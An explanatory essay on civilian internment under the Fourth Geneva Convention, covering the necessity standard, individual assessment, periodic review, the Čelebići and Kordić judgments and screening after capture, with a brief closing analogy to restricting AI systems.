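# Internment of civilians for security reasons under the Fourth Geneva Convention, its periodic review, and the restriction of AI systems

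## What internment is, and how it differs from holding prisoners of war

Internment is the detention of a person without criminal charge because the state holding them judges them a serious threat to its security in an armed conflict. According to *GC IV*, a post on the international-law blog EJIL: Talk!, the word has no legal definition, but lawyers generally understand it this way. The main rules for civilians are in the *Geneva Convention Relative to the Protection of Civilian Persons*, usually called the Fourth Geneva Convention, one of four treaties that states adopted in August 1949. The Third Convention covers prisoners of war, meaning captured members of enemy armed forces and a few similar groups. Both treaties let a state confine people who have committed no crime, and the camps may look much alike, but the reasons for confinement differ a good deal.

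Suppose an army captures two people on the same day. One is an enemy infantryman who surrendered with his unit. The other is a local electrician, a civilian whom an informer has accused of blowing up a railway transformer. The army may hold the infantryman because he is an enemy soldier, whatever he has done or would do if released. It may keep him until active hostilities end, which may take years, without reviewing his case. To intern the electrician, the army must find that he in particular threatens its security so gravely that no milder measure would be enough. He can challenge that finding before a court or board, which must review his case about every six months. The army must release him once the reason for holding him has gone, even if the war continues.

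### Prisoners of war

Article 21 of the Third Geneva Convention gives the power to hold prisoners of war. *The internment of protected persons and the Fourth Geneva Convention* (Orkin, 2024) traces this power to military necessity, because a soldier in a camp cannot return to the battlefield. Orkin is a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The EJIL: Talk! post gives two reasons to presume that the soldier would return if he were not held. International law gives soldiers a right to take a direct part in the fighting, so the threat they pose comes from their role. In many cases, a soldier's own national law also requires him to try to rejoin his forces, even from captivity. The Third Convention therefore contains no procedure for testing whether a prisoner of war is lawfully held.

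Holding prisoners of war is status-based detention, which means holding people because they belong to a category, with no finding about their own conduct or intentions. An army cook who wants only to go home is held as long as a sniper who would return to the fighting the next day. This blunt rule is easier to accept because uniforms and service records usually show who belongs to the category, which makes the rule easy to apply and hard to abuse. It is also easier to accept because soldiers get immunity in return. Their captors may not treat them as criminals merely for having fought, a protection that civilians who join in the fighting do not have.

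Disputes sometimes arise over who qualifies as a prisoner of war. The Third Geneva Convention extends that status to inhabitants of unoccupied territory who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader, provided they carry their arms openly and respect the laws of war. It also lets an occupying army intern former soldiers of the occupied country whom it had already set free, if it thinks this necessary because of their allegiance. Where there is doubt about whether a captured fighter belongs to one of the listed groups, a "competent tribunal" decides that question without considering how dangerous he is.

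A state can treat prisoners differently from one another in one way, by releasing some on parole. *Article 21* (2021), a chapter of the ICRC's updated commentary on the Third Convention, covers both parole and the entitlement to intern. A paroled prisoner gives his word, typically that he will not fight again, and his own government may then neither require nor accept service from him that would break the promise. The captor may offer parole, but the prisoner has no general right to it.

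### Civilians

No similar presumption applies to the electrician. Orkin points out that civilians are not combatants, so there is no inherent need to keep them from returning to a battlefield. Knowing that someone is a civilian also does little to help an army judge whether that person is a threat. The EJIL: Talk! post describes soldiers detaining people in combat zones, during house searches and at checkpoints, where the people stopped wear no uniform and most of them threaten no one. A rule that allowed the army to hold all civilians would let it detain a whole population to catch a few saboteurs.

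The law therefore requires individual assessment, meaning that a decision to restrict someone must be based on evidence about the threat that particular person poses. The ICRC's legal casebook entry *Civilian internees* concludes from this that a state may not intern entire groups of civilians collectively. The requirement is not explicit in the Convention but comes from a now well-established interpretation by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and the ICRC, and in several states' military manuals.

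Most of the Convention's safeguards apply to people it calls protected persons. Article 4 defines them as people in the hands of a party to an international armed conflict, or of an occupying power, of which they are not nationals, and whom the first three Geneva Conventions do not cover. This excludes a state's own citizens. It also excludes citizens of an allied state, and citizens of a neutral state who are in a warring state's territory. These last two exclusions apply only while the person's own country has normal diplomatic representation in the state that holds them, presumably because an embassy can then look after them.

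A protected civilian can still be interned, but the internment must follow rules. Civilians also keep their protected status if they do something hostile. Orkin counts spies and saboteurs among those the Fourth Convention covers, along with most employees of private military companies and fighters who do not meet the criteria of the other three Geneva Conventions. Article 5 does let the detaining power restrict some rights. In occupied territory, a person detained as a spy or saboteur can lose the right to communicate with the outside world where absolute military security requires it. The detaining power must still treat that person humanely and restore full rights as soon as security allows.

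Internment is also one of the two most severe measures that the Convention allows. The other is assigned residence, an order to live in a set place under supervision. Article 27 permits "measures of control and security" without listing them, and states have taken these to include milder steps, such as duties to register with the police or carry identity papers and bans on bearing arms. A state may use internment or assigned residence only when milder measures would not be enough. In its own territory, its security must make the step "absolutely necessary", and in occupied territory there must be "imperative reasons of security".

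The decision to intern rests on a judgment about one person at one time, which can become outdated, so the Convention requires review. Soon after the order, a review body (a court or administrative board that can end the internment) must reconsider the decision. Periodic review then checks at fixed intervals whether the reasons still hold. The infantryman's case has nothing comparable to review, because he was a soldier when he was captured and remains one.

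Internment often goes by other names in news reports and national statutes, including security detention, preventive detention and, most commonly, administrative detention. Administrative detention means detention by executive order without criminal trial. Governments also use it in peacetime, so the term is broader than internment, although people often treat the two as synonyms in the context of armed conflict.

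### Occupation and the two kinds of armed conflict

The Fourth Convention provides for internment in the detaining state's own territory, where the typical internee is an enemy national who was living there when war broke out, and in occupied territory, where any local inhabitant might be interned. Under the accepted definition, from the Hague Regulations of 1907, territory is occupied once it is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army", and only as far as that army can exercise its authority.

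This leaves a gap for an army still advancing through enemy country, which is neither at home nor, on the Hague definition, an occupier. Some lawyers conclude that the internment rules do not yet bind it. The EJIL: Talk! post objects that an invasion can drag on and may never become an occupation. It cites Afghanistan between October 2001 and June 2002, when the United States and its partners captured and held people in a war between states that never counted as an occupation. Jean Pictet, whose name the ICRC's first commentary on the Convention bears, argued in 1958 that control over the person is what matters, so even a patrol with no intention of staying must respect the Convention when it meets civilians. The Swiss jurist Marco Sassòli thinks this goes too far and would ask, rule by rule, how much control the invader has. The ICRC's current position is close to his. It holds that rules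 protecting individuals, including the article on internment in occupied territory, can apply from the invasion onwards, while duties to govern the place begin gradually as the invader gains control. States have not generally accepted this as binding law. If the army caught the electrician during its advance, the strict reading would leave him without the Convention's review procedure.

The rules described so far apply to international armed conflicts, which are wars between states. The treaties contain much less on non-international armed conflicts, which are wars between a state and an armed group or between such groups. Article 3, which all four Geneva Conventions share, requires humane treatment of anyone taking no active part in the fighting, including detainees, and forbids torture, hostage-taking and sentences without a proper trial. It has no rules on who may be interned or how the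 decision should be reviewed. Prisoner-of-war status does not exist in these wars either, so neither the civilian nor the prisoner-of-war model applies under treaty law. To help fill this gap, the ICRC has issued guidelines that set "imperative security reasons" as the minimum standard for internment in all situations of violence. The guidelines are based partly on policy, and states can decline to follow them.

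### Why neither form of holding is a punishment

A prison sentence punishes an act that a court has found proven, while internment and war captivity are meant to prevent what a person might do if free. For soldiers, this principle is much older than the 1949 Conventions. In September 1941 Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, protested against Germany's regulations for Soviet prisoners. He wrote that since the eighteenth century war captivity had come to be "neither revenge nor punishment", and that its only purpose was to keep prisoners from fighting again. The Nuremberg tribunal later quoted his protest, in a passage reproduced on the history website PHDN. One practical result is that Article 22 of the Third Convention, as reprinted in the *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023), bars states from putting prisoners of war in penitentiaries, except in particular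 cases where the prisoners' own interest justifies it.

The ICRC's *Prisoners of war and detainees protected under international humanitarian law* applies the same principle to civilians and concludes that internment, if it is purely a security measure, loses its justification when the security reason ends. Orkin adds that a state may not use internment to intimidate people or to put political pressure on the enemy, and that abuse can amount to unlawful confinement, which is a grave breach of the Convention and therefore a war crime. The Convention also lets a protected person ask to be interned, through the neutral state that looks after their country's interests, if their situation makes it necessary, which would make little sense if internment were a punishment.

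Arrest for a crime is a separate process. The army might prosecute the electrician for blowing up the transformer, but it would then have to prove the charge at a fair trial, and a court would set the sentence if he were convicted. To intern him, it need only show that he now poses a grave enough threat, not that he blew up anything. He gets no verdict and no release date. Because internment is not legally a punishment, its review is not a criminal proceeding and the detailed rules that protect defendants do not apply, though the internee may see little difference between internment and punishment. A state may also be tempted to intern people whom it suspects of past crimes but could not convict. The main legal obstacle to that is the requirement of a present threat.

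### The origin of the rules and the ICRC Commentaries

Before 1949 no treaty dealt comprehensively with civilians in enemy hands. The diplomatic conference of 1929 adopted conventions on the wounded and on prisoners of war, and recommended further study of the position of civilians. The ICRC presented a draft convention on civilians in Tokyo in 1934. Switzerland planned a conference for early 1940 to negotiate the new treaties, but the Second World War prevented it. During the war the ICRC persuaded several governments to apply the 1929 prisoner-of-war rules by analogy to many interned civilians. This gave those civilians some protection, but it depended on each government's consent.

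Before the Fourth Convention, the Nazis arrested and deported millions of civilians to concentration camps, where guards abused and killed people whom no court had tried, as Allison and Goldman recall in *Imprisonment of Civilian Population*. Governments elsewhere interned foreigners en masse because of their nationality. According to Orkin, the Convention's drafters set out to end such mass detention and to regulate strictly whatever internment remained. But Article 4 excludes a state's own nationals, so the internment rules would not have covered Germany's persecution of German citizens. The Nuremberg charter covered that persecution under crimes against humanity.

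The Fourth Geneva Convention takes much of its detail on food, hygiene and camp discipline from the law on prisoners of war, so interned civilians live under rules very similar to those for captured soldiers. The grounds for detaining and releasing them are different.

Courts and military lawyers rely heavily on the ICRC Commentaries, which interpret the Convention article by article. The first, edited by Pictet, appeared in 1958. The second came out in October 2025 after five years of work, and ICRC's *Protecting civilians in good faith* describes it as a digest of more than 75 years of state practice, court decisions and scholarly debate that also acknowledges diverging views. The Commentaries do not bind states, and the ICRC has a declared humanitarian purpose. Jean-Marie Henckaerts, who heads the updating project, argues that good faith requires interpreters to give effect to the Convention's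 protections and to read powers such as internment narrowly. That is a reasonable approach, but a government that wants more room to detain will often interpret the same words differently.

Governments and developers now face a similar choice with artificial intelligence. They can restrict an AI system based on evidence of what it does, or because of the class it belongs to, regardless of its own record.

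## The ground for internment: when security makes it necessary

Several articles of the Fourth Convention set out the legal ground for holding the electrician. Under Article 79, as reprinted in Britain's *Geneva Conventions Act 1957*, a state may intern protected persons only in accordance with Articles 41, 42, 43, 68 and 78. Article 43 covers review. The others, together with a general permission in Article 27, determine when a state may intern someone.

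### From measures of control to internment

Most of Article 27 protects people. It requires states to respect protected persons' honour, family rights, religion and customs, and to treat them humanely at all times. Only its last paragraph permits "measures of control and security", and only those that "may be necessary as a result of the war". The EJIL: Talk! post infers from this order that the drafters wanted the protections to govern every security measure. The ICRC's 2025 Commentary similarly reads the permission as suspending none of the other rights, and as requiring each measure to have a lawful purpose and to be necessary and proportionate.

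The words "as a result of the war" also limit which dangers can justify internment. Teferra (2016), in *National security and the right to liberty in armed conflict*, argues that a state can rely on the law of war only against threats connected with the armed conflict, however grave other threats are. A drug smuggler may do a lot of harm in wartime, but unless his trade helps the enemy, the state must deal with him through the police and the courts.

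Article 41 makes assigned residence and internment the most severe security measures a state may take in its own territory, and Article 78 sets the same limit in occupied territory with the words "at the most." The ICRC's 1958 Commentary treats internment as the more severe of the two because it generally means living in a camp with other internees.

Neither Article 42 nor Article 78 states outright that a state must try milder measures first. Lawyers derive that rule from the word "necessary" in both articles and from Article 41, which provides for internment only where other measures are inadequate. Norway's military manual makes the rule explicit. Cooper (2024), who was a member of the group that developed the manual, explains in *Internment pursuant to the Fourth Geneva Convention during an international armed conflict* that before interning a civilian, Norwegian forces must find that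 options such as deportation or regular reporting to the police would not protect security. Deportation can be an option only in a state's own territory, since Article 49 forbids an occupier to deport protected persons whatever its motive. Cooper accepts that the rule has less effect in some settings. A government in its own territory can usually enforce house arrest or a ban from an area, and an occupier can enforce some of these measures. Once troops have captured a civilian who was taking a direct part in the fighting, she sees few realistic alternatives to detention.

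Teferra breaks necessity into three tests, illustrated by a 2004 Israeli Supreme Court judgment on the route of the West Bank barrier. Holding the person must be rationally connected to the danger, there must be no less restrictive measure that would be enough, and the gain in security must be worth the loss of liberty. Suppose the electrician could reach the railway's transformers only because he held a pass to the depot. Holding him would prevent further sabotage, so it meets the first test. It fails the second if the army could get the same result by taking away his pass and making him report to a police station every morning.

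### The home standard and the occupation standard

Article 42 allows internment in a state's own territory only when security makes it "absolutely necessary", while Article 78 allows an occupier to intern a person if it "considers it necessary, for imperative reasons of security". Lawyers disagree about how much these standards differ.

Orkin stresses that both standards require the person to pose a threat to the security of the power holding them, and that the threat must make it necessary to intern that individual. Pictet thought the standard for occupied territory stricter. In 1958 he wrote that internment there should be "even more exceptional", because the question of nationality does not arise. Nearly everyone in an occupied town is an enemy national, so nationality singles out nobody, whereas in a state at war the people liable to internment are mostly enemy nationals among a population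 that is not. Teferra agrees and adds that the law presumes occupation to be temporary. The occupier has no sovereignty over the place or its people, so it should need a more compelling case to intern them.

The text gives only modest support to the view that Article 78 sets a stricter test than Article 42. "Imperative" in Article 78 sounds no stronger than "absolutely necessary" in Article 42, and the phrase "considers it necessary" in Article 78 seems to leave the occupier more room for its own judgment. The articles differ more clearly in what they protect. The Israeli Supreme Court has held that an occupier may restrict people's rights for the sake of military security, but not for its broader national interests. A British delegate drew a similar line at the 1949 conference, where he called military security a much narrower criterion than national security. If a merchant in an occupied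 port helps foreign firms evade the occupier's trade sanctions, he may damage its economy, but Article 78 would not allow his internment unless he also endangered its troops or administration. So the two articles probably require a similar degree of danger, and differ more in the kind of danger that counts.

The ICRC has become less trusting of occupiers since 1958. Just Security (2026) quotes the first Commentary's assurance that "supreme rights are not, generally speaking, in any danger" from occupiers' administrative security measures. The 2025 Commentary generally avoids such language, after decades in which governments interpreted many of the Convention's articles and exceptions in ways that expanded their own power.

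### Internment as a sentence under Article 68

Article 68 uses "internment" in a different sense, as a punishment. It covers people in occupied territory who commit an offence meant solely to harm the occupier, without attacking the life or limb of its personnel, creating a grave collective danger or seriously damaging its property. Tearing down military notices would be an example. The occupier's courts may impose simple imprisonment or internment, for a time proportionate to the offence, and may convert a prison sentence into internment of the same length.

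Internment under Article 68 looks like an exception to the principle that internment is not a punishment. *Procedural principles and safeguards for internment/administrative detention in armed conflict* (Pejic, 2005) cites the 1958 Commentary, which explains that the drafters wanted military courts to be able to give minor offenders the better living conditions of internees and keep them apart from common criminals. Under Article 68 a court convicts someone of a past act and sets a term, whereas under Article 78 the authorities assess a future danger and set no term. If the electrician did wreck the transformer, and trains carrying the occupier's troops depended on it, his offence would probably be too serious for internment under Article 68. He would face an ordinary criminal trial, or internment under Article 78 if he remained dangerous.

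### What can make a civilian a threat

The Convention does not list the conduct that can justify internment, and according to the EJIL: Talk! post, it is doubtful that anyone could write such a list. The clearest cases are civilians who take a direct part in the fighting. Teferra's examples include shooting a passing soldier, planting a bomb in an encampment, destroying communications, trying to free prisoners of war, deliberately misleading troops and gathering intelligence for the enemy. Pictet described such conduct more broadly as subversive activity inside a state's territory and acts that directly assist an enemy power.

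Conduct further from the battlefield can also qualify. The EJIL: Talk! post lists operational intelligence gathering, "the specific financing of military operations" and training for specific operations. The word "specific" matters because someone who pays for the explosives used against a railway has helped with an operation, while someone who gives to a political movement that also has an armed wing has a much looser connection to any attack. The same distinction seems to apply between recruiting men for a sabotage cell and praising the enemy's cause. Membership alone is a weak ground. Teferra argues, based on Israeli case law, that a tenuous link to an organisation is not enough and that the authorities must look at what the person contributed to it.

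A person may be a threat because of what they are able to do, even if they have not yet done anything threatening. In its 1998 judgment in the Čelebići case, the Yugoslavia tribunal followed Pictet in accepting that someone's activities, knowledge or qualifications may make them a real threat to a state's present or future security. An enemy national who designed the state's air-defence radar might be such a threat if he wanted to go home during the war. This widens the ground for internment a good deal, but the state must still inquire into what this engineer knows and would probably do with it, rather than intern engineers as a class.

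The state has to judge whether conduct meets the standard, and according to the EJIL: Talk! post, it should do so in good faith. The post also gives practical reasons for restraint. Needless detention uses up resources, lowers the morale of detention staff and reduces a military campaign's legitimacy, especially abroad.

### Purposes the ground excludes

Internment is meant to prevent future acts, so a past act matters only as evidence of what the person may do next. Teferra would require a real possibility that they will repeat it or do something similar. The Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein conceded in 1978 that states do give in to the temptation to intern suspects when they could not convict them or want to avoid exposing an informer in court. He thought that even then the reason must, "at least in theory", be fear of similar acts in future.

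A state also may not intern one person to deter others, a purpose close to the intimidation that Article 33 prohibits. In the *Ajuri* case of 2002, which concerned assigned residence in the occupied territories, the Israeli Supreme Court held that the army could not move an innocent person merely to deter others. It did allow the commander to weigh deterrence once he had shown that the person was dangerous. This limit is hard to enforce, since a commander who mainly wants to deter can usually present some evidence of danger.

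According to Pejic, holding someone to exchange for prisoners or to extract a concession is hostage-taking, which Article 34 prohibits outright.

A civilian's intelligence value is not enough by itself to justify internment either. Suppose the electrician's neighbour saw who hid the explosives but had no part in it. The army may question her, but Teferra holds that it may not intern her solely to gather intelligence if she poses no threat herself. Article 31 separately forbids physical or moral coercion to obtain information.

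Article 27 forbids adverse distinction on grounds that include race, religion and political opinion. Pictet allowed that a hostile attitude to the state could matter once a person acted on it. Article 27 does not name nationality, and the Convention takes some account of it elsewhere, for instance in its rule on refugees from enemy states. But Pictet thought the strict wording of Article 42 meant that states could no longer treat "the mere fact of being an enemy subject" as a sufficient reason for internment.

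### How much suspicion is enough

A state will rarely be certain what a civilian will do. The Čelebići trial judgment requires "serious and legitimate" reasons to think that the person may seriously harm the state's security, for example by sabotage or espionage. In *Ajuri*, Aharon Barak, then president of the Israeli Supreme Court, required administrative evidence, which a criminal court might not admit, showing "clearly and convincingly" that without the measure there is a reasonable possibility of real danger. The evidence must therefore be strong, but it only has to establish a possibility of harm, not a probability.

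In *Ajuri*, the army had ordered three West Bank Palestinians, all relatives of men involved in attacks, to live in the Gaza Strip. The court upheld the orders against a woman who had sewn explosive belts and a man who had acted as a lookout. It cancelled the order against a third relative, who had fed and driven his wanted brother, because his help did not make him dangerous enough to justify it.

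Norway's manual requires "reasonable grounds" for internment in every case, but it requires less suspicion as the threat becomes graver. Specific information that people are about to attack Norwegian troops with lethal weapons justifies internment on weaker evidence than a suspicion that someone is passing on useful military information. This makes sense because a small chance of many deaths may matter more than a large chance of a minor leak. But it also allows internment on weaker evidence when frightened soldiers are most likely to make mistakes, so the approach depends heavily on someone checking the first decision soon afterwards.

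Teferra concludes that the standard of necessity should be at least as strict in war as in peace, because the potential for abuse is greater in armed conflict. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, already requires absolute necessity for security detention in peacetime.

### The individual requirement that states rejected in 1949

At the diplomatic conference of 1949, delegates rejected a proposal that Article 42 require states to assess each person individually when first deciding whom to intern. Orkin explains that a state at war may urgently need to detain very large numbers of people before it can examine each case. Delegates who defended collective internment also thought individual assessment too slow and too expensive.

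Some readers could fairly treat the wording of Article 42 as strong evidence that it permits collective first measures. The article refers to "protected persons" in the plural and does not mention individual cases, but Article 43 entitles "any protected person" to reconsideration and requires the review body to consider "his or her case". The two articles can be read together as a sequence in which the state interns a group first and considers individual cases at the review. Pictet's Commentary also gives this reading some support. In his comments on Article 78, Pictet ruled out collective measures and insisted on separate decisions, and he presented this as part of what made occupied territory different.

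The individual reading has nevertheless prevailed for both articles. The main argument for it, as Cooper puts it, is that collective internment carries too great a risk of holding people for whom it is not absolutely necessary. A state that interns a whole village cannot know that its security requires holding each villager, and the treaty permits internment only when it is necessary. Under the general rules of treaty interpretation, drafting history is also a supplementary aid, which comes after the treaty's words, context and purpose. Cooper adds that collective internment fits badly with the growth of human rights law since 1949, in particular its ban on arbitrary detention.

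Rule 6.88 of Norway's manual allows internment only on "an individual assessment of the threat presented by a given individual". Orkin finds the same approach in Denmark's 2016 manual and Belgium's 2009 manual. These manuals offer limited support for the requirement because all three countries are small European states that have interned few civilians in recent wars. Cooper also notes that Norway's manual mixes law with policy, so it does not prove that Norway considers itself legally bound on every point.

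The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to. Orkin accepts that a state may intern many people at once, provided that it eventually establishes the ground for each of them. Pejic is stricter and applies the requirement to both the initial decision to intern and any decision to prolong internment. Cooper suggests a quick first assessment of each person, followed by a fuller one. Under any of these views, soldiers may stop a crowd in an emergency, but the views differ on how soon soldiers must begin to treat its members separately. Armies try to do this through screening after capture, which the next section covers. The most useful legal answer on timing came from the appeal in the Čelebići case.

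### The Čelebići camp

In the spring of 1992, as war spread through newly independent Bosnia and Herzegovina, Bosnian Muslim and Bosnian Croat forces took control of the municipality of Konjic and attacked nearby villages where Serbs lived. They arrested many inhabitants, most of them men, and took them to a former Yugoslav army compound at Čelebići. Guards crowded prisoners into a metal hangar and a narrow tunnel. Over the following months they beat some to death, tortured others and raped women held there.

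The Yugoslavia tribunal tried four men. Zdravko Mucić had commanded the camp, Hazim Delić was his deputy and Esad Landžo was a guard. The prosecution claimed that the fourth, Zejnil Delalić, had authority over the camp as a coordinator of the Bosnian forces in the area. The trial judges gave judgment in November 1998 and the Appeals Chamber in February 2001.

The defence argued that the Convention did not cover the prisoners because they were Bosnian citizens held by Bosnian forces, and Article 4 excludes a state's own nationals. The judges held that they were protected persons because their captors regarded them as belonging to the enemy, in a war that had split the country along ethnic lines and in which the Bosnian Serbs fought with Belgrade's backing. The Appeals Chamber confirmed that allegiance and the real relationship between prisoner and captor matter more than formal citizenship.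 This was a bold reading of the text, but without it the Convention would protect few people in conflicts of this kind.

The trial judges left states wide discretion to decide who is a threat, and they accepted that some of the prisoners had possessed weapons. They held, however, that being a national of the enemy party, or aligned with it, is not a valid reason for interning anyone, and that being a man of military age is not necessarily one either. They found no serious and legitimate reason for interning a significant number of the prisoners. They concluded that the camp was a collective measure against a group chosen mainly for its ethnic background, and that a state may never intern civilians on a collective basis.

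Even prisoners whom the Bosnian forces might have had reason to arrest were entitled to a review. A military commission had questioned prisoners at the camp in June 1992 and sorted them by their suspected part in the fighting. It stopped work after about a month and had no power to order anyone's release, so the judges found that it did not satisfy Article 43. They added that a review body must set aside any internment based on considerations other than security.

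The Appeals Chamber turned these findings into a test with two independent branches. Confinement of a civilian is unlawful if the captor lacks reasonable grounds to believe that its own security makes the confinement absolutely necessary. It also becomes unlawful if the captor fails to provide the review that Article 43 requires, even if the detainee is a saboteur whom the captor had good reason to arrest.

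The judges also addressed the problem that had worried delegates in 1949, accepting that a state needs some time after an arrest to find out whether a civilian is dangerous. But the state may hold the civilian only for the minimum time needed to establish whether the suspicion has any objective basis. This short period gives states the emergency power that the rejected proposal might have denied them. The judges set no limit in days, so a government holding thousands of captives could argue that it needs a long time.

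### Kordić and Čerkez, and the crime of unlawful confinement

The tribunal applied the same reasoning to Bosnian Croat forces in the case of Dario Kordić, a political leader, and Mario Čerkez, a brigade commander. After attacks around the town of Vitez in April 1993, these forces rounded up Bosnian Muslim civilians and held them in places that included a cinema, a school and a veterinary station. The defence argued that the detentions served security or the detainees' own safety. In February 2001 the trial judges rejected both arguments as unfounded. They described internment as an exceptional measure that a state may take only after carefully considering each case, and never collectively. In December 2004 the Appeals Chamber repeated the two-part Čelebići test. It upheld Kordić's 25-year sentence, which also covered killings and other crimes, and reduced Čerkez's from 15 years to six.

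Much of the support for the rule against collective internment comes from these two cases, and the violations in both were clear. The captors had rounded up people by ethnic group and could offer little evidence about individuals. Neither case involved a government that detained a large group in good faith during an emergency and then promptly began to examine each person. The judgments bind only the people on trial, although courts and governments elsewhere treat them as strong authority.

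The charge rested on Article 147 of the Convention, which lists unlawful confinement as a grave breach alongside wilful killing, torture and hostage-taking. Under Article 146, every party to the Convention must search for people suspected of a grave breach and either try them or hand them over for trial, whatever their nationality. Since these articles apply only to wars between states, the judges in both cases first had to find that the fighting in Bosnia was part of an international conflict.

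The Čelebići appeal also settled who commits the crime. A person commits it by ordering a civilian's detention without reasonable grounds, by accepting a civilian into custody without knowing of such grounds, or by failing to release a prisoner despite having the power to do so and knowing that no good reason for the detention remains. Working in an unlawful camp is not enough, and the judges upheld Delić's acquittal on this charge, although they upheld convictions against him for violence against the prisoners. They held that Mucić had a duty to release the prisoners because, as commander, he had the power to do so and knew that they had received no proper review.

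## From capture to an internment order

The Čelebići judges allowed a state only the time it needs to find out whether its suspicion of a civilian has any basis. By then, officers must release the person, hand them over for prosecution or order their internment. The Convention contains dozens of rules for internees and very few for the hours and days before internment.

### Capture and screening

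If an army already knows that a civilian is dangerous, Cooper explains, commanders and staff officers choose a measure such as internment before his capture, and the troops who arrest him carry out an order. More often, soldiers make the first decision quickly, in response to a threat or something suspicious. Norwegian forces' operating procedures or training may include examples of situations that justify internment. After soldiers bring a captive to a base, qualified staff consider his case in more detail. If the soldiers doubt whether their rules allow internment, they can hold him temporarily while a higher command decides, usually within a set time limit.

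Suppose a patrol arrests the electrician at home one night because of what the informer said. The officer who screens him the next morning has little evidence beyond the accusation. Pejic, a former senior legal adviser at the ICRC, warned in a 2024 post on its law and policy blog that malicious informants from the same community sometimes supply the intelligence that leads to an arrest. She also described soldiers taking civilians from their homes merely because of their work, or rounding up people who lived near the site of an attack. So the officer has to ask whether the informer gains anything from the arrest, and whether any other evidence places the electrician near the transformer.

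Sometimes the officer must also work out which Convention applies. If the patrol had caught the electrician firing at troops alongside a militia, he might qualify as a prisoner of war. Vité and Gallino (2025), legal and policy advisers at the ICRC, note in *Complying with IHL in large-scale conflicts* that determining a captive's status can take further investigation, for example into whether he carried his arms openly or was a spy or a mercenary. If his status is in doubt, the Third Convention protects him as a prisoner of war until a tribunal decides it.

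The screening matters because each lawful outcome comes with its own protection. A criminal suspect has the right to a fair trial, and an internee has the right to a review. If the army holds the electrician as neither, it must still treat him humanely, but he has nobody to appeal to.

### The missing start date and the two-week proposal

The Convention does not specify when a civilian's internment begins, whereas a soldier's begins as soon as he falls into enemy hands. Article 43 entitles a person "who has been interned" to reconsideration, and Article 78 regulates "decisions" on internment. Both articles presuppose a decision to intern, but neither sets a deadline for making it.

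A state can exploit this gap by never deciding whether to order internment. Pejic writes that detaining authorities may hold civilians on alleged security grounds for unspecified periods without issuing internment orders or setting up a review process, and with no possibility of release before the conflict ends. The electrician, like the infantryman, then stays in custody until the war is over without any finding about him, but he lacks the infantryman's immunity from prosecution for fighting.

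In her view, any civilian whom an army detains would ideally count immediately as an internee, or as a criminal suspect if there were grounds for that. She concedes that neither the law nor state practice works this way, since it can take time to establish what someone did and with whom. She therefore proposes that if an army detains a civilian for security reasons related to the conflict and has neither released him nor designated him a criminal suspect within two weeks, the law should treat him as an internee from then on.

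The two-week figure comes from Article 136, which requires each party to a conflict to set up an information bureau to record and pass on news of the protected persons it holds. The state must promptly report to its bureau any measure it takes against those "kept in custody for more than two weeks", in assigned residence or interned. It is unclear whether people in custody for more than two weeks are a separate group, or whether internment and assigned residence are examples of such custody. Pictet's 1958 Commentary suggests that they are separate, and explains that the drafters saw no need to record detentions of two weeks or less. Pejic infers from the wording that a state should issue any internment order within two weeks.

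This interpretation of the treaty is open to doubt. Article 136 requires a state to report a detention after two weeks, which is different from requiring it to decide what to do with the detainee. Pictet's account also makes the inference harder to draw. In describing what the ICRC had wanted, he mentioned civilians arrested "for security reasons" as well as those accused of offences. If those arrested for security reasons form a separate group, the drafters may have expected some people to remain in custody for more than two weeks without an internment order.

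The proposal is easier to defend as a sensible deadline borrowed from another part of the Convention. It would stop a state from avoiding the rules simply by not calling a detention internment. For the detention to be lawful, the army would still have to show that security required it. Armies might, however, treat the two weeks as time they are entitled to use. The Čelebići standard is the minimum time necessary, which for the electrician might be two days if the army only has to check his employer's records and question the informer.

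Pejic expects some military practitioners to object that an internment process takes extra staff, transport and time. She accepts that this may be true, but answers that the safeguards are legal obligations. She also argues that war is expensive anyway, and that it is hard to accept that a state can find resources for every other part of a campaign but not for the civilians it detains. This is a good answer to a government unwilling to fund the process, but it is less helpful to, for example, an officer who has 5,000 captives, six interpreters and a front line that moved 30 kilometres that day.

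To ease the officer's problem, Vité and Gallino argue that a state should do most of the work in peacetime. It should estimate how many people it might detain, pass the laws that define its review bodies, and train guards and interpreters. It should also plan its information bureau, because setting one up can take a long time. Troops need practice in moving captives safely off the battlefield and in keeping accurate records from the point of capture. A state that has done none of this may be unable to screen thousands of people within two weeks, but it caused much of that difficulty itself. A state that prepared and then captured far more people than anyone expected has a stronger case for more time.

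### Article 5 and suspected spies

Article 5 of the Fourth Convention allows a state to suspend some of a suspect's rights during this early period. In its own territory, a state that definitely suspects a particular protected person of activity hostile to its security may deny that person any right under the Convention whose exercise would harm that security. An occupier may suspend only the right to communicate.

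The rule would matter if the electrician belonged to a sabotage cell, because a letter home, or even news of his arrest, could warn the others to run. But Pictet thought that the ordinary rules already met the need for secrecy in most cases. In a passage on Article 5 that Pejic cites, he pointed out that the state has two weeks to report a detention, which would usually satisfy "any legitimate security requirements". A government that wants to keep a detention secret for longer should therefore have an unusual reason.

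Article 5 also requires suspicion of an individual, so a state cannot use it to cut off a whole camp. If the state prosecutes the suspect, it must still give him a fair trial.

It is less clear whether Article 5 can delay the review of an internment. In occupied territory, an internee keeps the right to appeal because the occupier may suspend only communication, but he will find it hard to prepare a case if he cannot reach his family or a lawyer. For a state's own territory, the article's wording is broad enough for a government to argue that a hearing itself would be dangerous. This argument seems weak, because the state appoints the review body and can keep secret evidence from the internee, so the review need not reveal anything to the enemy.

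### Detention during an invasion

Some lawyers think the Convention's structure shows that the internment rules do not bind an army that is still advancing. A few opening articles protect the whole population of the countries at war, while most of the rest, including the internment rules, apply to a state's own territory, occupied territory or both. No article expressly covers territory that an army has entered but does not yet occupy. According to the EJIL: Talk! post, supporters of this view add that the drafters did not intend the internment rules to apply there, and that an army could not carry them out in a fast-moving operation. These lawyers would instead protect detainees through customary law and human rights law.

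According to the post, these substitutes are weak. Customary law describes procedure only in general terms, and some states deny that their human rights obligations apply outside their own territory. An army also cannot always tell when an invasion has ended and an occupation has begun.

Other lawyers go further and claim that civilians whom an army captures during an invasion are not protected persons. According to Just Security, this would let the army remove them to a third country, where the Convention would not protect them either. The 2025 Commentary rejects this reading because the definition in Article 4 mentions no geographical limit.

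Pictet's test is control over the person, so the electrician would get a review wherever the patrol caught him. But if the test applied to every rule, a passing patrol would have duties that only an administration can perform, such as keeping a town supplied with food.

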